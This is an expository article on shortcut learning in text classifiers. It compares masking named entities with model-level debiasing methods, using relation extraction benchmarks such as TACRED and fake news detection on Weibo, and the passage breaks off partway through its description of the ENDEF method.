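# Masking named entities versus debiasing the model as remedies for shortcut learning

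## What shortcuts are and the two ways to stop a model using them

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model predicts from a cue that goes with the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. In text classification, where a model gives each text a label such as "positive" or "false", the cue may be a punctuation mark, a stock phrase or the name of a person, company or country. There are two kinds of remedy for shortcuts based on names. Entity masking deletes or replaces the names before the text reaches the model. Model-level debiasing leaves the text unchanged and reduces the names' influence by adjusting the training procedure, the model's internal workings or its final scores.

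Take an invented film review, with an invented director and screenwriter:

*Varga directs well, but Holt's script lets Varga down.*

Suppose a model has to label reviews as positive or negative, and its training data contain 1,000 reviews that mention Varga, 900 of them positive. The rule "Varga means positive" is right for 90% of those reviews, and the model can learn it from one word, without learning how "but" and "lets down" affect the praise before them. The rule mislabels this review, which is negative. If Varga's next two films are bad and only 30% of the new reviews are positive, the rule will mislabel most of them.

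### Cues in the data and cues in the model

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions. Other researchers attach the word to the cue itself. The definition that Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, take over from earlier work requires that the cue be easy to represent, that it predict the label in the training data, and that its association with the label change under a relevant distribution shift. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data on which people later test or use it. With A for the cue and Y for the label, the last two requirements are:

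P_train(Y | A) ≠ P_train(Y) and P_new(Y | A) ≠ P_train(Y | A)

For Varga, the probability of a positive label given the name is 0.9 in training and 0.3 afterwards.

Neither inequality involves the model, so a cue can satisfy both without a model relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction", with an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether a model uses a cue, Ravuru and Srivastava edit it out of the text while keeping the meaning, then measure how much the prediction changes. Of ten candidate cues, nine passed this test for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two widely used language models trained on the same data.

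Names become shortcuts partly because of how people gather data. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes a search engine that returns mostly positive reviews for famous films, so the film's title and the label share a cause even though the title has no effect on anyone's opinion. Names are also easy to learn because the same string recurs across texts. A pretrained model has associations with many names even before training on the task begins. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023) uses the term "entity bias" for predictions that rely too much on such associations and too little on the text. The link between a name and a label can also reverse, as it may for "Donald Trump" in news data from different years. In an earnings call, the company's name can let a model that has already learned how the company fared recall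 the outcome without analysing the call.

### Masking the name

Masking begins with finding the names, usually with a named-entity recogniser, a program that marks each name and its type. Recognisers make mistakes. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) used one that has a recall of just over 91%, so it misses nearly one name in eleven, and the model can still use those names as shortcuts. It also marked "Earth" and "Sun" as locations in a question about eclipses, and masking them made the question unanswerable.

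Once the recogniser has found the names, there are five common things to do with them.

| Operation | The review becomes | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | directs well, but 's script lets down. | The other words | Grammar, type, identity, and the sign that a name stood there |
| Generic placeholder | [MASK] directs well, but [MASK]'s script lets [MASK] down. | Most of the grammar; the position of each name | Type; which mentions belong to the same person |
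| Typed placeholder | PERSON directs well, but PERSON's script lets PERSON down. | Grammar and type | Which mentions belong to the same person |
| Numbered placeholder | PERSON_1 directs well, but PERSON_2's script lets PERSON_1 down. | Grammar, type, and identity within the document | Who the people are; any link to other documents |
| Substitution | Moreno directs well, but Adler's script lets Moreno down. | Grammar, type, ordinary-looking text, and identity within the document if each name always gets the same replacement | Who the people are; the truth of statements about them |

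Losing track of who is who does little harm when labelling the review as negative, because the verdict lies in "lets down". But a model can't answer a question about who let whom down if a generic or typed placeholder has turned the director and the writer into the same token. Consistent with this, Deußer and colleagues found that numbered placeholders did better than typed or generic ones on a test of multi-step reasoning.

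Substitution yields the most natural text, but it also brings in whatever the model associates with the new name. Those associations can be substantial. *What is in a name?* (2025) reports that changing only the characters' names in book plots markedly lowered the similarity between models' numerical representations of the two versions. Drawing the new names at random during training solves part of the problem, because each name then appears with every label and so doesn't predict any of them.

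How long a replacement stays fixed matters more than how it looks. Deußer and colleagues also tried random strings, replacing "London" with "Xj92Lp" wherever it occurs in the dataset. This hides the city from a human reader, but it would not stop a model from learning shortcuts in training. A string that always stands for Varga is just a new name for Varga, and a model can learn that it means "positive". Numbered placeholders avoid this problem only if the numbering restarts with each document.

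### Reducing the name's influence inside the model

Model-level methods keep "Varga" in the review. They fall into five families, according to where they intervene.

**Bias-only models.** A bias-only model receives the suspected cue and nothing else, here the word "Varga" with the rest of the review blanked out, and so measures what the name alone predicts. Engineers can subtract its output when the main model makes a prediction:

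adjusted score(y) = score(y | whole review) − λ · score(y | "Varga")

where y is a label and λ sets how much to take away. If the whole review puts "positive" 1 point ahead and the name alone puts it 2 points ahead, then with λ = 1 "negative" wins by 1 point. The alternative is to combine the two models during training. In a product of experts, the training procedure multiplies their probabilities and computes the error on the result. Reviews that the name alone already gets right produce little error, so the main model learns mostly from the others, and at test time it works by itself.

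**Reweighting** counts some examples more heavily than others during training. Giving each of the 100 negative Varga reviews a weight of 9 makes them equal in total to the 900 positive ones, so the name stops predicting the label. Dropping 800 positive reviews has the same effect but wastes data. Related methods minimise the error on whichever group of examples the model handles worst, or retrain only the model's last layer on balanced groups. All these methods need a list of cues or a substitute for one. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) use a deliberately weak model as the substitute, and treat the examples it misclassifies as those where the shortcuts fail. They also point out that reweighting mostly changes the final classification layer and leaves the representations beneath it largely unchanged.

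A penalty adds a term to the training objective, which becomes error + λR, where R grows with the model's reliance on the shortcut. R can measure how much the prediction changes when one name replaces another, or the size of certain weights. Penalties on weight size don't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate features. Hong and colleagues prove, for a linear model on top of extracted features, that penalising squared weights shrinks the shortcut's weight and can shrink those of legitimate features too. Penalising absolute values can be worse, because when a shortcut and a legitimate feature are perfectly correlated, training may keep the shortcut and set the legitimate feature's weight to zero.

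Pruning removes weights or whole units that seem to contribute much to the cue's effect and little to the task. Removing a weight means setting it to zero. A short round of further training usually follows. Choosing what to prune is difficult because the same weights often handle many different inputs, so cutting those that respond to "Varga" may also make the model worse at handling other names.

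**Editing activations.** Activations are the numbers a model computes from a particular text before making its prediction. A simple linear classifier, or probe, is trained to detect from these numbers whether the review mentions Varga. The probe's weights define a direction w in the space of activations, and the edit removes the part of each activation vector h that lies along w: h′ = h − (h·w)w, where w has length 1. Engineers repeat this step until a new probe can no longer detect the mention. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect, so information about the name that is encoded nonlinearly may remain.

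### Why ordinary accuracy cannot settle the matter

The usual way to test a model is to split one dataset at random, train on the larger part and measure accuracy on the rest. Nine-tenths of the Varga reviews are then positive in both parts, so the shortcut works as well in the test as in training. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, and a test on similar pictures could not have shown which. It had used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved to other corners.

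Language models show the same gap on a larger scale. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the random elements of training. Accuracy on ordinary test data ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On one simple case, recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

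Choosing a model by its accuracy on ordinary test data can even favor the one that relies most on shortcuts, because shortcuts often produce correct answers on that data and a successful remedy loses some of them. Korakakis and colleagues compared ten debiasing methods with plain training on three language tasks. Plain training had the best average accuracy on ordinary data, at 87.8% against 85.4% to 87.4% for the debiasing methods. It had the worst on test sets where the shortcuts fail, at 50.7% against 61.0% to 67.1%.

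### Four tests that change the data

**Testing on a later time period** means training the model on reviews up to a certain year and testing it on reviews written afterwards. This is close to real use, so a fall in accuracy reflects a real loss of performance. The cause is harder to establish, because topics and vocabulary change along with directors' fortunes. A good result doesn't rule out the shortcut either, since it will keep working if Varga keeps making good films. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* finds this weakness in most of the leading datasets for testing models on shifted data, where the harmful correlations don't shift in a way that would expose a model's reliance on them. The paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break an old correlation.

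Testing a model in **another domain** shows whether its skill carries over to a new setting, such as from newspaper reviews to posts on a fan forum. It shows nothing about the Varga rule if nobody on the forum mentions Varga. Averages can also mislead. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of standard test sets, sometimes more than half of the whole, in which models with higher accuracy on ordinary data did worse. Results from Korakakis and colleagues suggest that this test may have little in common with tests aimed at a shortcut. Three earlier methods gained 10 to 12 points where the shortcuts fail, but less than one point on average across six tasks in other domains.

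To build a **challenge set**, researchers select or write items for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as negative reviews of Varga's films. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" into restaurant and shop reviews, more often in those with higher ratings, and reversed the pattern in the challenge set. BERT's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 36.4%. Only the link between the word and the rating had changed, so the drop came from BERT's reliance on that link.

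Challenge sets written from scratch are worse at isolating a shortcut, because the new items tend to be difficult in other ways too. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets aimed at the same shortcut, the assumption that two sentences with mostly the same words agree in meaning. The model scored 56.2% on items written for the purpose, some of which depended on passive constructions rare in the training data, and 93.6% on items picked from ordinary test data. A high score can also mislead, because a model that has learned the opposite rule, "Varga means negative", will do well on a set of negative Varga reviews. The score therefore needs to be compared with one on ordinary test data.

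A swap test changes only the name in a sentence, such as "Varga" to "Moreno", and measures how far the model's prediction moves. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) use sentences whose wording already determines the right label, so any change in the prediction must come from the name. The change can be large. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), a sentiment model's scores for the highest- and lowest-scoring names in the same sentence differed by an average of 0.36 to 0.42.

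Of the four tests, this one gives the most direct evidence that a model uses a name. It doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that labels every review "positive" would pass. It is also a poor way to compare masking with debiasing. Once a masking program has replaced both "Varga" and "Moreno" with PERSON_1, the model receives identical text and must return identical scores, so a pass shows only that the program found the names.

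### Three questions for any application

Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to distinguish useless cues from partly informative ones. The probability of necessity is the chance that the true label would change if the cue were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to a text without it would produce the label. A director's name in a review scores low on both, and ideally a model would ignore it. The word "not" doesn't determine the label by itself, but the label is often impossible to determine without it. Removing such a cue from the text or the activations causes information loss, a fall in legitimate predictive content. Some names are also informative. In "this film is on a level with *Titanic*", an example adapted from Joshi and colleagues, the title conveys the reviewer's opinion. A swap test has no clear pass mark for such cues, because the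 prediction should change when the cue does.

If masking creates text unlike the model's training data, a fall in accuracy could come from either the missing information or the unfamiliar text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed random words from test sentences and found that accuracy depended on how the words were removed. Replacing words with a mask token often reduced accuracy less than deleting the same words. When they added masked copies to the training data, the differences almost vanished. Masking in both training and use therefore measures information loss more fairly than masking in use alone. For a large language model that nobody intends to retrain, replacing words with other words is better than masking them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness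 of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that texts with masked or erased words were often out of distribution for an instruction-tuned model, while texts with fluent replacements stayed in distribution.

Masking a cue may not work if the model can recover it from the remaining text. A feature that gives away a removed cue is called a proxy. If Holt has written all of Varga's films and nobody else's, masking only "Varga" doesn't help, because Holt's name still identifies him. Masking both names may still leave a film title or a favourite location, and Deußer and colleagues note that large language models are good at identifying people from poorly anonymised text. Model-level methods leave the cue itself in the text. After training with a product of experts, Joshi and colleagues could extract word overlap from a model's representations more easily than before. The method may still work, because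 a model can carry information that has no effect on its predictions. A probe shows that the cue is available, but a swap test or a challenge set is needed to show whether the model still uses it.

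## Relation extraction: masking the two names or subtracting their effect

In relation extraction, a model is given a sentence with two marked entities, the subject and the object. It picks the relation the sentence states between them from a fixed list, or outputs "no relation". In a sentence about Irene Morgan Kirkaldy, "who was born and reared in Baltimore", the relation between her and the city is city of birth. Search engine companies store such facts in knowledge graphs, databases of entities and the relations between them.

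In principle, the wording of a sentence determines the relation between the two names in it. "Mary gave birth to Jerry" means that Mary is Jerry's parent, and the same would hold for any other pair of names. But a model can use names as shortcuts in this task too. If Switzerland is often somebody's country of residence in the training data, the model may predict that relation for a sentence that mentions a person and Switzerland without connecting them. Relation extraction is convenient for comparing masking with model-level debiasing because the two names are already marked in the data, so neither remedy has to find them.

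### TACRED and its names

Most experiments on this question use TACRED, a dataset that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues introduced in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (2017). Its 106,264 examples cover 41 relations and "no relation". A model that always answered "no relation" would be right 79.5% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure. Researchers instead use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's stated relations that are correct) and recall (the share of the true relations that the model finds). Micro-F1 pools all examples, so common relations dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores of the individual relations, so a relation with ten examples counts as much as one with a thousand.

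TACRED gives a model many chances to learn names. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) counted only 420 different subjects in the 15,509 test examples, and one company, ShopperTrak, is the subject of 270 of them. They also found wrong entity annotations in more than 10% of the test examples, including one that labels Bank of America as a person.

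The relation labels also contain errors, some of which may reward the shortcut. Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, cite a relabelling of the development and test data that found 6.62% of the labels wrong. They suspect that some annotators looked at the two entities and chose a relation without reading the whole sentence. Scoring against such labels favours models that also rely on the entities alone over models that use the whole sentence. In line with this suspicion, giving a model the entities' types raised its score by 3.1 to 3.9 points on the original test set, but by only 0.5 to 1.5 points after Zhou and Chen removed the examples with disputed labels.

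### What typed masking costs

Zhang and colleagues masked both entities in their system with typed placeholders, such as PERSON-SUBJ for the subject and CITY-OBJ for the object. They did this to give the model the entities' types and to stop it from fitting its predictions to specific names. Their ablation test removed other parts of the system one at a time but did not remove the masking, so it does not measure how much masking helped or hurt.

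Masking had mixed effects on accuracy in the measurements by Zhou and Chen and by Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, although later papers often cite both as evidence that it lowers accuracy. The table gives micro-F1 on TACRED, with Peng and colleagues' results in the 2020 column and Zhou and Chen's in the others.

| What the model sees | BERT, 2020 | BERT base, 2021 | BERT large, 2021 | RoBERTa large, 2021 |
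|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with names | 68.3 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| Sentence with typed placeholders | 68.6 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 60.9 |
| Sentence with names and types | – | 71.5 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| Sentence with generic placeholders | 57.0 | – | – | – |
| Names only | 46.6 | – | – | – |
| Types only | 27.7 | – | – | – |

For BERT, typed placeholders did slightly better than names because they supply the entity type. The loss from hiding the name appears only when BERT is given the type in both cases, and it is about two points. Generic placeholders, which also hide the type, lowered BERT's score by 11 points, so most of the useful information BERT gets from a name in this dataset is its type.

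At least part of RoBERTa's ten-point drop has a different cause. Zhou and Chen link it to the new placeholder tokens, whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them in the model) start at random values. When they wrote the types as ordinary words between punctuation marks and kept the names, RoBERTa reached 74.6. The new tokens can't explain the whole drop, since RoBERTa scored 71.0 when the same kind of token appeared beside the names. But a masked sentence has nothing else in the entity's place, so RoBERTa has to learn what each token means from TACRED alone. Its score of 60.9 therefore reflects both the loss of information and the unfamiliar tokens.

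Peng and colleagues also found that, with typed placeholders, BERT kept 95.7% of the correct answers it had given with names. Some of its earlier errors disappeared. For example, one sentence says that a woman "was born in Washington state", and BERT had answered "state of residence", probably because Washington occurred only with that relation in training. The placeholders also led to new errors. In a sentence that identifies a boy as Ruben and then as Ruben van Assouw, the relation is "alternate names", but the placeholders hide that one name contains the other, and BERT answered "no relation".

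Replacing names with generic placeholders lowers accuracy partly because it removes information and partly because it exposes how poorly the model reads the rest of the sentence. Peng and colleagues sampled the errors that BERT made only with placeholders and excluded the mislabelled ones. In 31% of the rest, even a human reader could not have identified the relation from the masked sentence. Another 27% had become ambiguous, for instance between a country and a state. In the remaining 42%, the sentence still stated the relation clearly but BERT missed it, because it had been relying on the names to make up for poor reading. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) reports a more extreme result, in which some models on some datasets did better with the two names alone than with the sentence when its names were masked.

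Zhou and Chen argue for keeping names in the input because they help even when they don't appear in the training data. They tested this on the 4,599 TACRED test examples whose entities never occur in the training data. With types available in both conditions, adding the names raised BERT large's score from 75.8 to 77.0 and RoBERTa's from 69.4 to 78.7. The models can't have learned from TACRED what these names predict, so the gain must have another source. A name may reveal a finer type than "organization", or it may let the model use facts from pretraining, such as where a politician was born. A model that answers from those facts still isn't inferring the relation from the sentence. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

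### Subtracting the names' effect

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, subtract the output of a bias-only model, as in the Varga example, and add two further corrections. Their method, CoRE, works on a model that has already finished training:

1. Run the model on the full sentence. The result, Y_x, is a score for each relation.
2. Mask every word except the two names and run the model again. This is the bias-only run, and its result is Y_names.
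3. Mask the names as well. The result, Y_empty, shows which relations the model favors whatever the input.
4. Subtract the last two from the first: Y_final = Y_x − λ1·Y_names − λ2·Y_empty.
5. Rule out relations that don't fit the entities' types, and choose the highest score among the rest.

Wang, Chen and colleagues choose λ1 and λ2 by searching values between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.1 and keeping the pair that scores best on validation data. They use that pair for every test sentence. ENDEF, a method for detecting fake news, also uses a names-only model, and some methods for large language models similarly compare outputs with and without a context.

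One of the paper's cases concerns a woman named Bibi, whose fellow farmhands demand that she convert to Islam. She refuses. The correct answer for Bibi and Islam is "no relation", but a RoBERTa model answered "religion", and gave the same answer when it saw only the two names. With invented scores, λ1 = 0.5 and λ2 = 0.2, the correction works like this:

| Relation | Full sentence | Names only | Empty input | Final score |
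|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 − 2.0 − 0.0 = 3.0 |
| No relation | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 3.6 |
| Country of residence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |

"No relation" now scores highest. If another sentence did state that Bibi was a Muslim, the full-sentence scores might be 8.0 for "religion" and 2.0 for "no relation". The same subtraction would leave 6.0 and 1.1, so "religion" would still score higher. Typed masking might not correct the original error, because if the placeholder for "Islam" identifies it as a religion, the two types favor the same wrong answer as the two names did.

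Wang, Chen and colleagues also checked how often the names-only run agrees with the full run. When a RoBERTa model answered "title", "employee of" or "origin" in the full run, it gave the same top answer from the names alone more than half the time. The wording and the names may point to the same relation, so agreement doesn't prove that the model didn't use the wording. But it means that CoRE has an effect of the names to subtract even in many sentences where the original answer was right.

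The main results are for LUKE, a language model trained on text and a knowledge graph, with frequent entities in its vocabulary. The evaluation uses TACRED's own test set and a challenge set containing only the test examples for which the names suggest the wrong relation.

| LUKE, macro-F1 | Ordinary test | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.8 | 51.9 |
| With entity masking | 57.9 | 54.5 |
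| With CoRE | 61.7 | 69.3 |

On these figures masking loses 0.9 points on the ordinary test and gains 2.6 on the challenge set, while CoRE gains 2.9 and 17.4.

### A challenge set that favors subtraction

The large gain needs caution, because the challenge set depends on the same names-only prediction that CoRE subtracts. Let y be the true relation and w the relation with the highest names-only score. Leaving aside λ2, the subtraction changes the true relation's lead over w by

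λ1·(Y_names(w) − Y_names(y)).

The challenge set includes an example only if w and y differ. The term in brackets is then positive, so with a positive λ1 the subtraction always raises the true relation's score relative to that of the relation the names suggest. In an excluded example, the true relation has the highest names-only score, so the subtraction reduces its lead over every other relation. The filter therefore removes the examples on which CoRE could do harm by subtracting correct evidence. CoRE can still fail on the challenge set, because a third relation may score highest. But the ordinary test contains both kinds of example, so CoRE's gain of 2.9 points there is the better guide to the method's overall effect.

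This argument holds fully when the same model selects the examples and supplies the scores for subtraction. If the models differ, it holds only to the extent that their predictions from the names alone agree.

*Rethinking Relation Extraction* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the filter also sharply reduces the share of "no relation" examples. A model can then raise its score by predicting a relation more often. CoRE may do this through its empty-input term, because a model trained on TACRED is likely to favor "no relation" when the input is empty.

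CoRE also rules out relations that don't fit the entity types, while plain LUKE does not. RECENT, an earlier method built around this restriction, had a macro-F1 of 63.3 on the ordinary test, higher than LUKE with CoRE. The ablation suggests that the restriction contributed little to CoRE's gain on that test. Without the names-only term, the score was 59.5, so the restriction and the empty-input term together can account for only 0.7 points of the gain, assuming the restriction stayed in force. The ablation did not cover the challenge set, where the gain is six times as large.

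The masking baseline is doubtful too. Besides macro-F1, the CoRE paper reports a micro-F1 of 72.3 for LUKE with entity masking, just 0.4 below plain LUKE. Wang, Hooi and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the CoRE team, report the same 72.3 for a version of "entity mask" that keeps both the name and the type in the text, but 44.9 for LUKE with typed placeholders and no names. Both papers also give identical scores for plain LUKE, CoRE and two reweighting methods, so the numbers probably come from the same runs. If so, the "masked" model in the CoRE comparison still had the names in its input, and its scores of 57.9 and 54.5 are not results for masking.

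### Tests that replace the names

Researchers can avoid the names-only filter by putting new names into the test sentences. Wang, Hooi and colleagues replaced names with others of the same type, drawn from a list of 902,007 people and 24,933 organizations. If a model still gave the right answer, they replaced the names again, up to 200 times. Scores on the resulting test set, ENTRED, are therefore close to the worst case, and fewer attempts would give higher scores.

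This test shows the effect of typed masking more clearly. RoBERTa with names and types scored 74.6 on TACRED but 49.3 on ENTRED. With typed placeholders, it scored 60.9 on TACRED and 61.3 on ENTRED. Masking lowered the score by about 14 points on TACRED, where the names were helpful, and raised it by 12 on ENTRED, where they were misleading. Part of that gain is automatic in any test that swaps names, because masking hides the names from the model.

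Tests of CoRE with new names give conflicting results. Wang, Hooi and colleagues found that it raised LUKE's score from 45.0 to 61.7, nearly as large a gain as on the filtered challenge set. On a similar test, He and colleagues found an increase from 44.4 to 47.9. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, CoRE lowered RoBERTa's score from 62.3 to 61.2. That paper suggests two reasons: CoRE suits data in which all relations are equally common, and its λ values are chosen on validation data with the original names. The second problem applies to any method whose strength has to be tuned. If the names usually point to the right relation in the validation data, the best setting subtracts little of their effect, and it will be too weak when the names become misleading.

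Papers also use the same name for tests of different difficulty. RoBERTa with names and types has a micro-F1 of 74.6 on TACRED in both *A Causal View* and the study by Wang, Hooi and colleagues, but on ENTRED it scores 68.9 in one and 49.3 in the other. The number of replacement rounds may explain part of this difference. Scores on these sets are therefore comparable only within a paper.

He and colleagues built their own test, DREB, to avoid the faults of the filtered set. DREB keeps the original mix of relations. To build it, they used a names-only model to choose replacement names that reveal as little as possible about the relation, then used GPT-2, an older language model, to choose the most natural of the resulting sentences. They compared five existing remedies on DREB. Training LUKE with a product of experts raised its DREB score from 44.4 to 47.6 but lowered its score on ordinary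 TACRED from 70.8 to 63.3. CoRE did about as well on DREB and lost less than a point on TACRED.

Their own method, MixDebias, did far better, scoring 62.4 on DREB and 69.9 on TACRED. It copies each training sentence with different names of the same types, then penalizes the model more the further its predictions for the original and the copy differ. It also gives less weight to examples where the names seem to have a strong effect. Nearly all the benefit comes from the copies. LUKE's score on DREB fell to 45.8 without them, but only to 62.1 without the reweighting.

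The result supports combining the two remedies by altering names during training but still giving them to the finished model. It shares a weakness with CoRE's result. MixDebias trains a model to give the same answer when a name is replaced with another of the same type, and DREB tests for that same behaviour. Training and DREB draw their replacement names from different lists, so the model can't have memorised the test names, but success on DREB doesn't show that the model will cope with other changes in the data.

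### Keeping part of the name

Two further methods blur the names inside the model, so that it keeps a rough idea of who or what is involved. *A Causal View* does this by mixing each name with similar ones. For each token of a name, the method finds the three tokens with the closest embeddings. It then forms the convex hull of the four, which is the set of all their weighted averages:

p = w0·e0 + w1·e1 + w2·e2 + w3·e3,

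where e0 is the original embedding, e1 to e3 are its neighbors, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. During training, a random point p from this set replaces the embedding each time. After training, the centre of the set replaces it. If the neighbors of "Bill Gates" are "Steve Jobs" and "Jeff Bezos", the mixture retains what the three have in common, such as being a person, and loses much of the specific link to Microsoft.

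Using more neighbors lowers the score on ordinary TACRED, but with too few, the mixture stays so close to the original name that the model can still use the shortcut. The method is also limited in RoBERTa, which has no embeddings for whole entities. The mixing therefore applies to separate tokens, and the neighbors of a fragment of a rare surname may not resemble the person at all. Even so, the neighbors add information that a type label lacks, since the method still gained 0.7 points on TACRED and 2.9 with replaced names when the input already included the types.

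Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, blur names with random noise, and let the model learn how much each one needs. For a name token with embedding x, a small network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The method draws a random vector z = μ + ε·σ, where ε is standard normal noise, and replaces the embedding with

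x′ = (1 − β)·x + β·z.

The best results came with β = 0.5, which mixes the original and noisy name embeddings equally. All other words keep their original embeddings. The training objective adds a penalty for the distance between each name's distribution and the same standard normal distribution. Differences between the names' distributions raise this penalty, so training keeps them only if they reduce the task error enough to offset the increase.

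The table compares the methods by micro-F1. In each pair, the first number is for ordinary TACRED and the second is for TACRED with replaced names. The 2023 results are from *A Causal View*, and the 2025 results are from Mensah and colleagues.

| Method | RoBERTa, 2023 | RoBERTa, 2025 | LUKE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.1 / 62.3 | 70.8 / 61.5 | 71.1 / 63.8 |
| Masking | 61.4 / 61.9 | 62.0 / 60.6 | 63.6 / 61.7 |
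| Random same-type names | 66.6 / 65.8 | 67.1 / 61.2 | 66.6 / 60.3 |
| CoRE | 71.3 / 61.2 | – | – |
| Neighboring names | 70.8 / 68.0 | 70.5 / 67.5 | 68.6 / 64.8 |
| Variational | – | 70.7 / 67.2 | 70.4 / 66.5 |

Both blurring methods lowered RoBERTa's score by less than half a point on the ordinary test and raised it by about six points with replaced names. The two methods performed similarly with RoBERTa, but the variational method did better with LUKE. Masking lowered scores by seven to ten points on the ordinary test and did no better than the plain model even with replaced names, although only the typed placeholders gave the models entity types. BERT did much better with similar placeholders, which suggests that the way they were inserted is partly to blame.

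Mensah and colleagues repeated the comparison on financial text (REFinD) and biomedical text (BioRED). On REFinD, replacing the names made little difference to any method. Plain LUKE fell from 75.0 to 73.4, and the variational method from 75.4 to 74.8. On BioRED, plain LUKE fell from 56.9 to 51.8, and the variational method from 61.2 to 58.7. The BioRED figures are hard to interpret because masked LUKE also fell, from 53.2 to 40.2. If the placeholders had hidden every name that changed, its score would have stayed about the same. The modified test set must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps through names that the masking left in the text.

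They also propose σ² as a measure of how much the model relies on each name, with a higher value meaning that it relies more on the context. The financial data fit this reading poorly. With replaced names, the score was 74.0 over the broadest set of examples but 54.6 for the tenth with the highest σ². If the model was using the context in those examples, replacing the names should have lowered the score only slightly. Mensah and colleagues attribute the drop to weak clues in the context, which is possible, but then a high σ² doesn't show that the model has found a better basis for its answer.

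### Large language models

The blurring methods need access to a model's embeddings, and Mensah and colleagues say that theirs doesn't easily extend to large language models. *A Causal View* adapts the idea of neighboring names to models that accept only text. It replaces each of the two names with a placeholder and defines the placeholder in the prompt with similar names, which the model itself generates. For example, a placeholder "can be any of" Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Steve Jobs.

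The experiment tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on sentences that state a different relation between two entities from the one in the original source. With defined placeholders, GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 71.8. Without the definitions, it never gave the remembered relation, but its F1 was only 37.9, so removing the shortcut completely also removed much of the information it needed to answer. GPT-3.5 gave the remembered relation more often when the two original names were in matching positions in their lists of examples, apparently because it could pair them up again.

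Replacing names in the test sentences can make large language models' scores harder to interpret. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well these models classify relations after an automatic tool has swapped well-known entities for others. The researchers did not check how many names the tool missed or whether the new sentences sounded natural. They warn that relations such as "father" and "mother" depend on attributes of the people involved, so a new name can change what the sentence means. They therefore do not treat a change in the scores as direct evidence that a model had memorised the original entities.

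## Fake news detection: entities whose link to the label reverses over time

A fake news detector labels news items as real or fake. Engineers train it on past news and use it on future news, so every detector faces a distribution shift. A politician or company can appear in mostly true stories one year and mostly false ones the next, so the shift occurs without researchers having to replace names, as they did in relation extraction.

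### Names on Weibo before and after 2018

In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) counted real and fake items about particular entities on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Four of their ten examples show how much the link between a name and a label can change.

| Entity | Items, 2010–2017 | Share fake | Items, 2018 | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
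| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
| Nanjing | 158 | 69% | 51 | 8% |

A model that learned "Trump means real" from the first period would misclassify about two-thirds of the Trump items in the second. The share of all items that were fake changed much less, from about 25% in the first period to 20% in 2018, so it can't explain the reversals.

Some of the early figures rest on very few items. The 3% figure, for example, is one fake story out of 29 items. Each name is also rare. The Trump items make up about 2% of the 2018 data, so correcting every error caused by "Trump means real" would raise overall accuracy by less than two points. Large gains would require many names to reverse at once.

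### How ENDEF trains a detector

ENDEF, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, adds a bias-only model during training and discards it afterwards. CoRE, by contrast, subtracts the names' effect at prediction time. ENDEF works as follows:

1. A named-entity recogniser lists the entities in the item.
2. The detector reads the whole item, names included, and outputs a score r_P. A positive score means "fake" and a negative one "real". Almost any text classifier can serve as the detector.
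3. A second model reads only the list of entities and outputs its own score, r_E.
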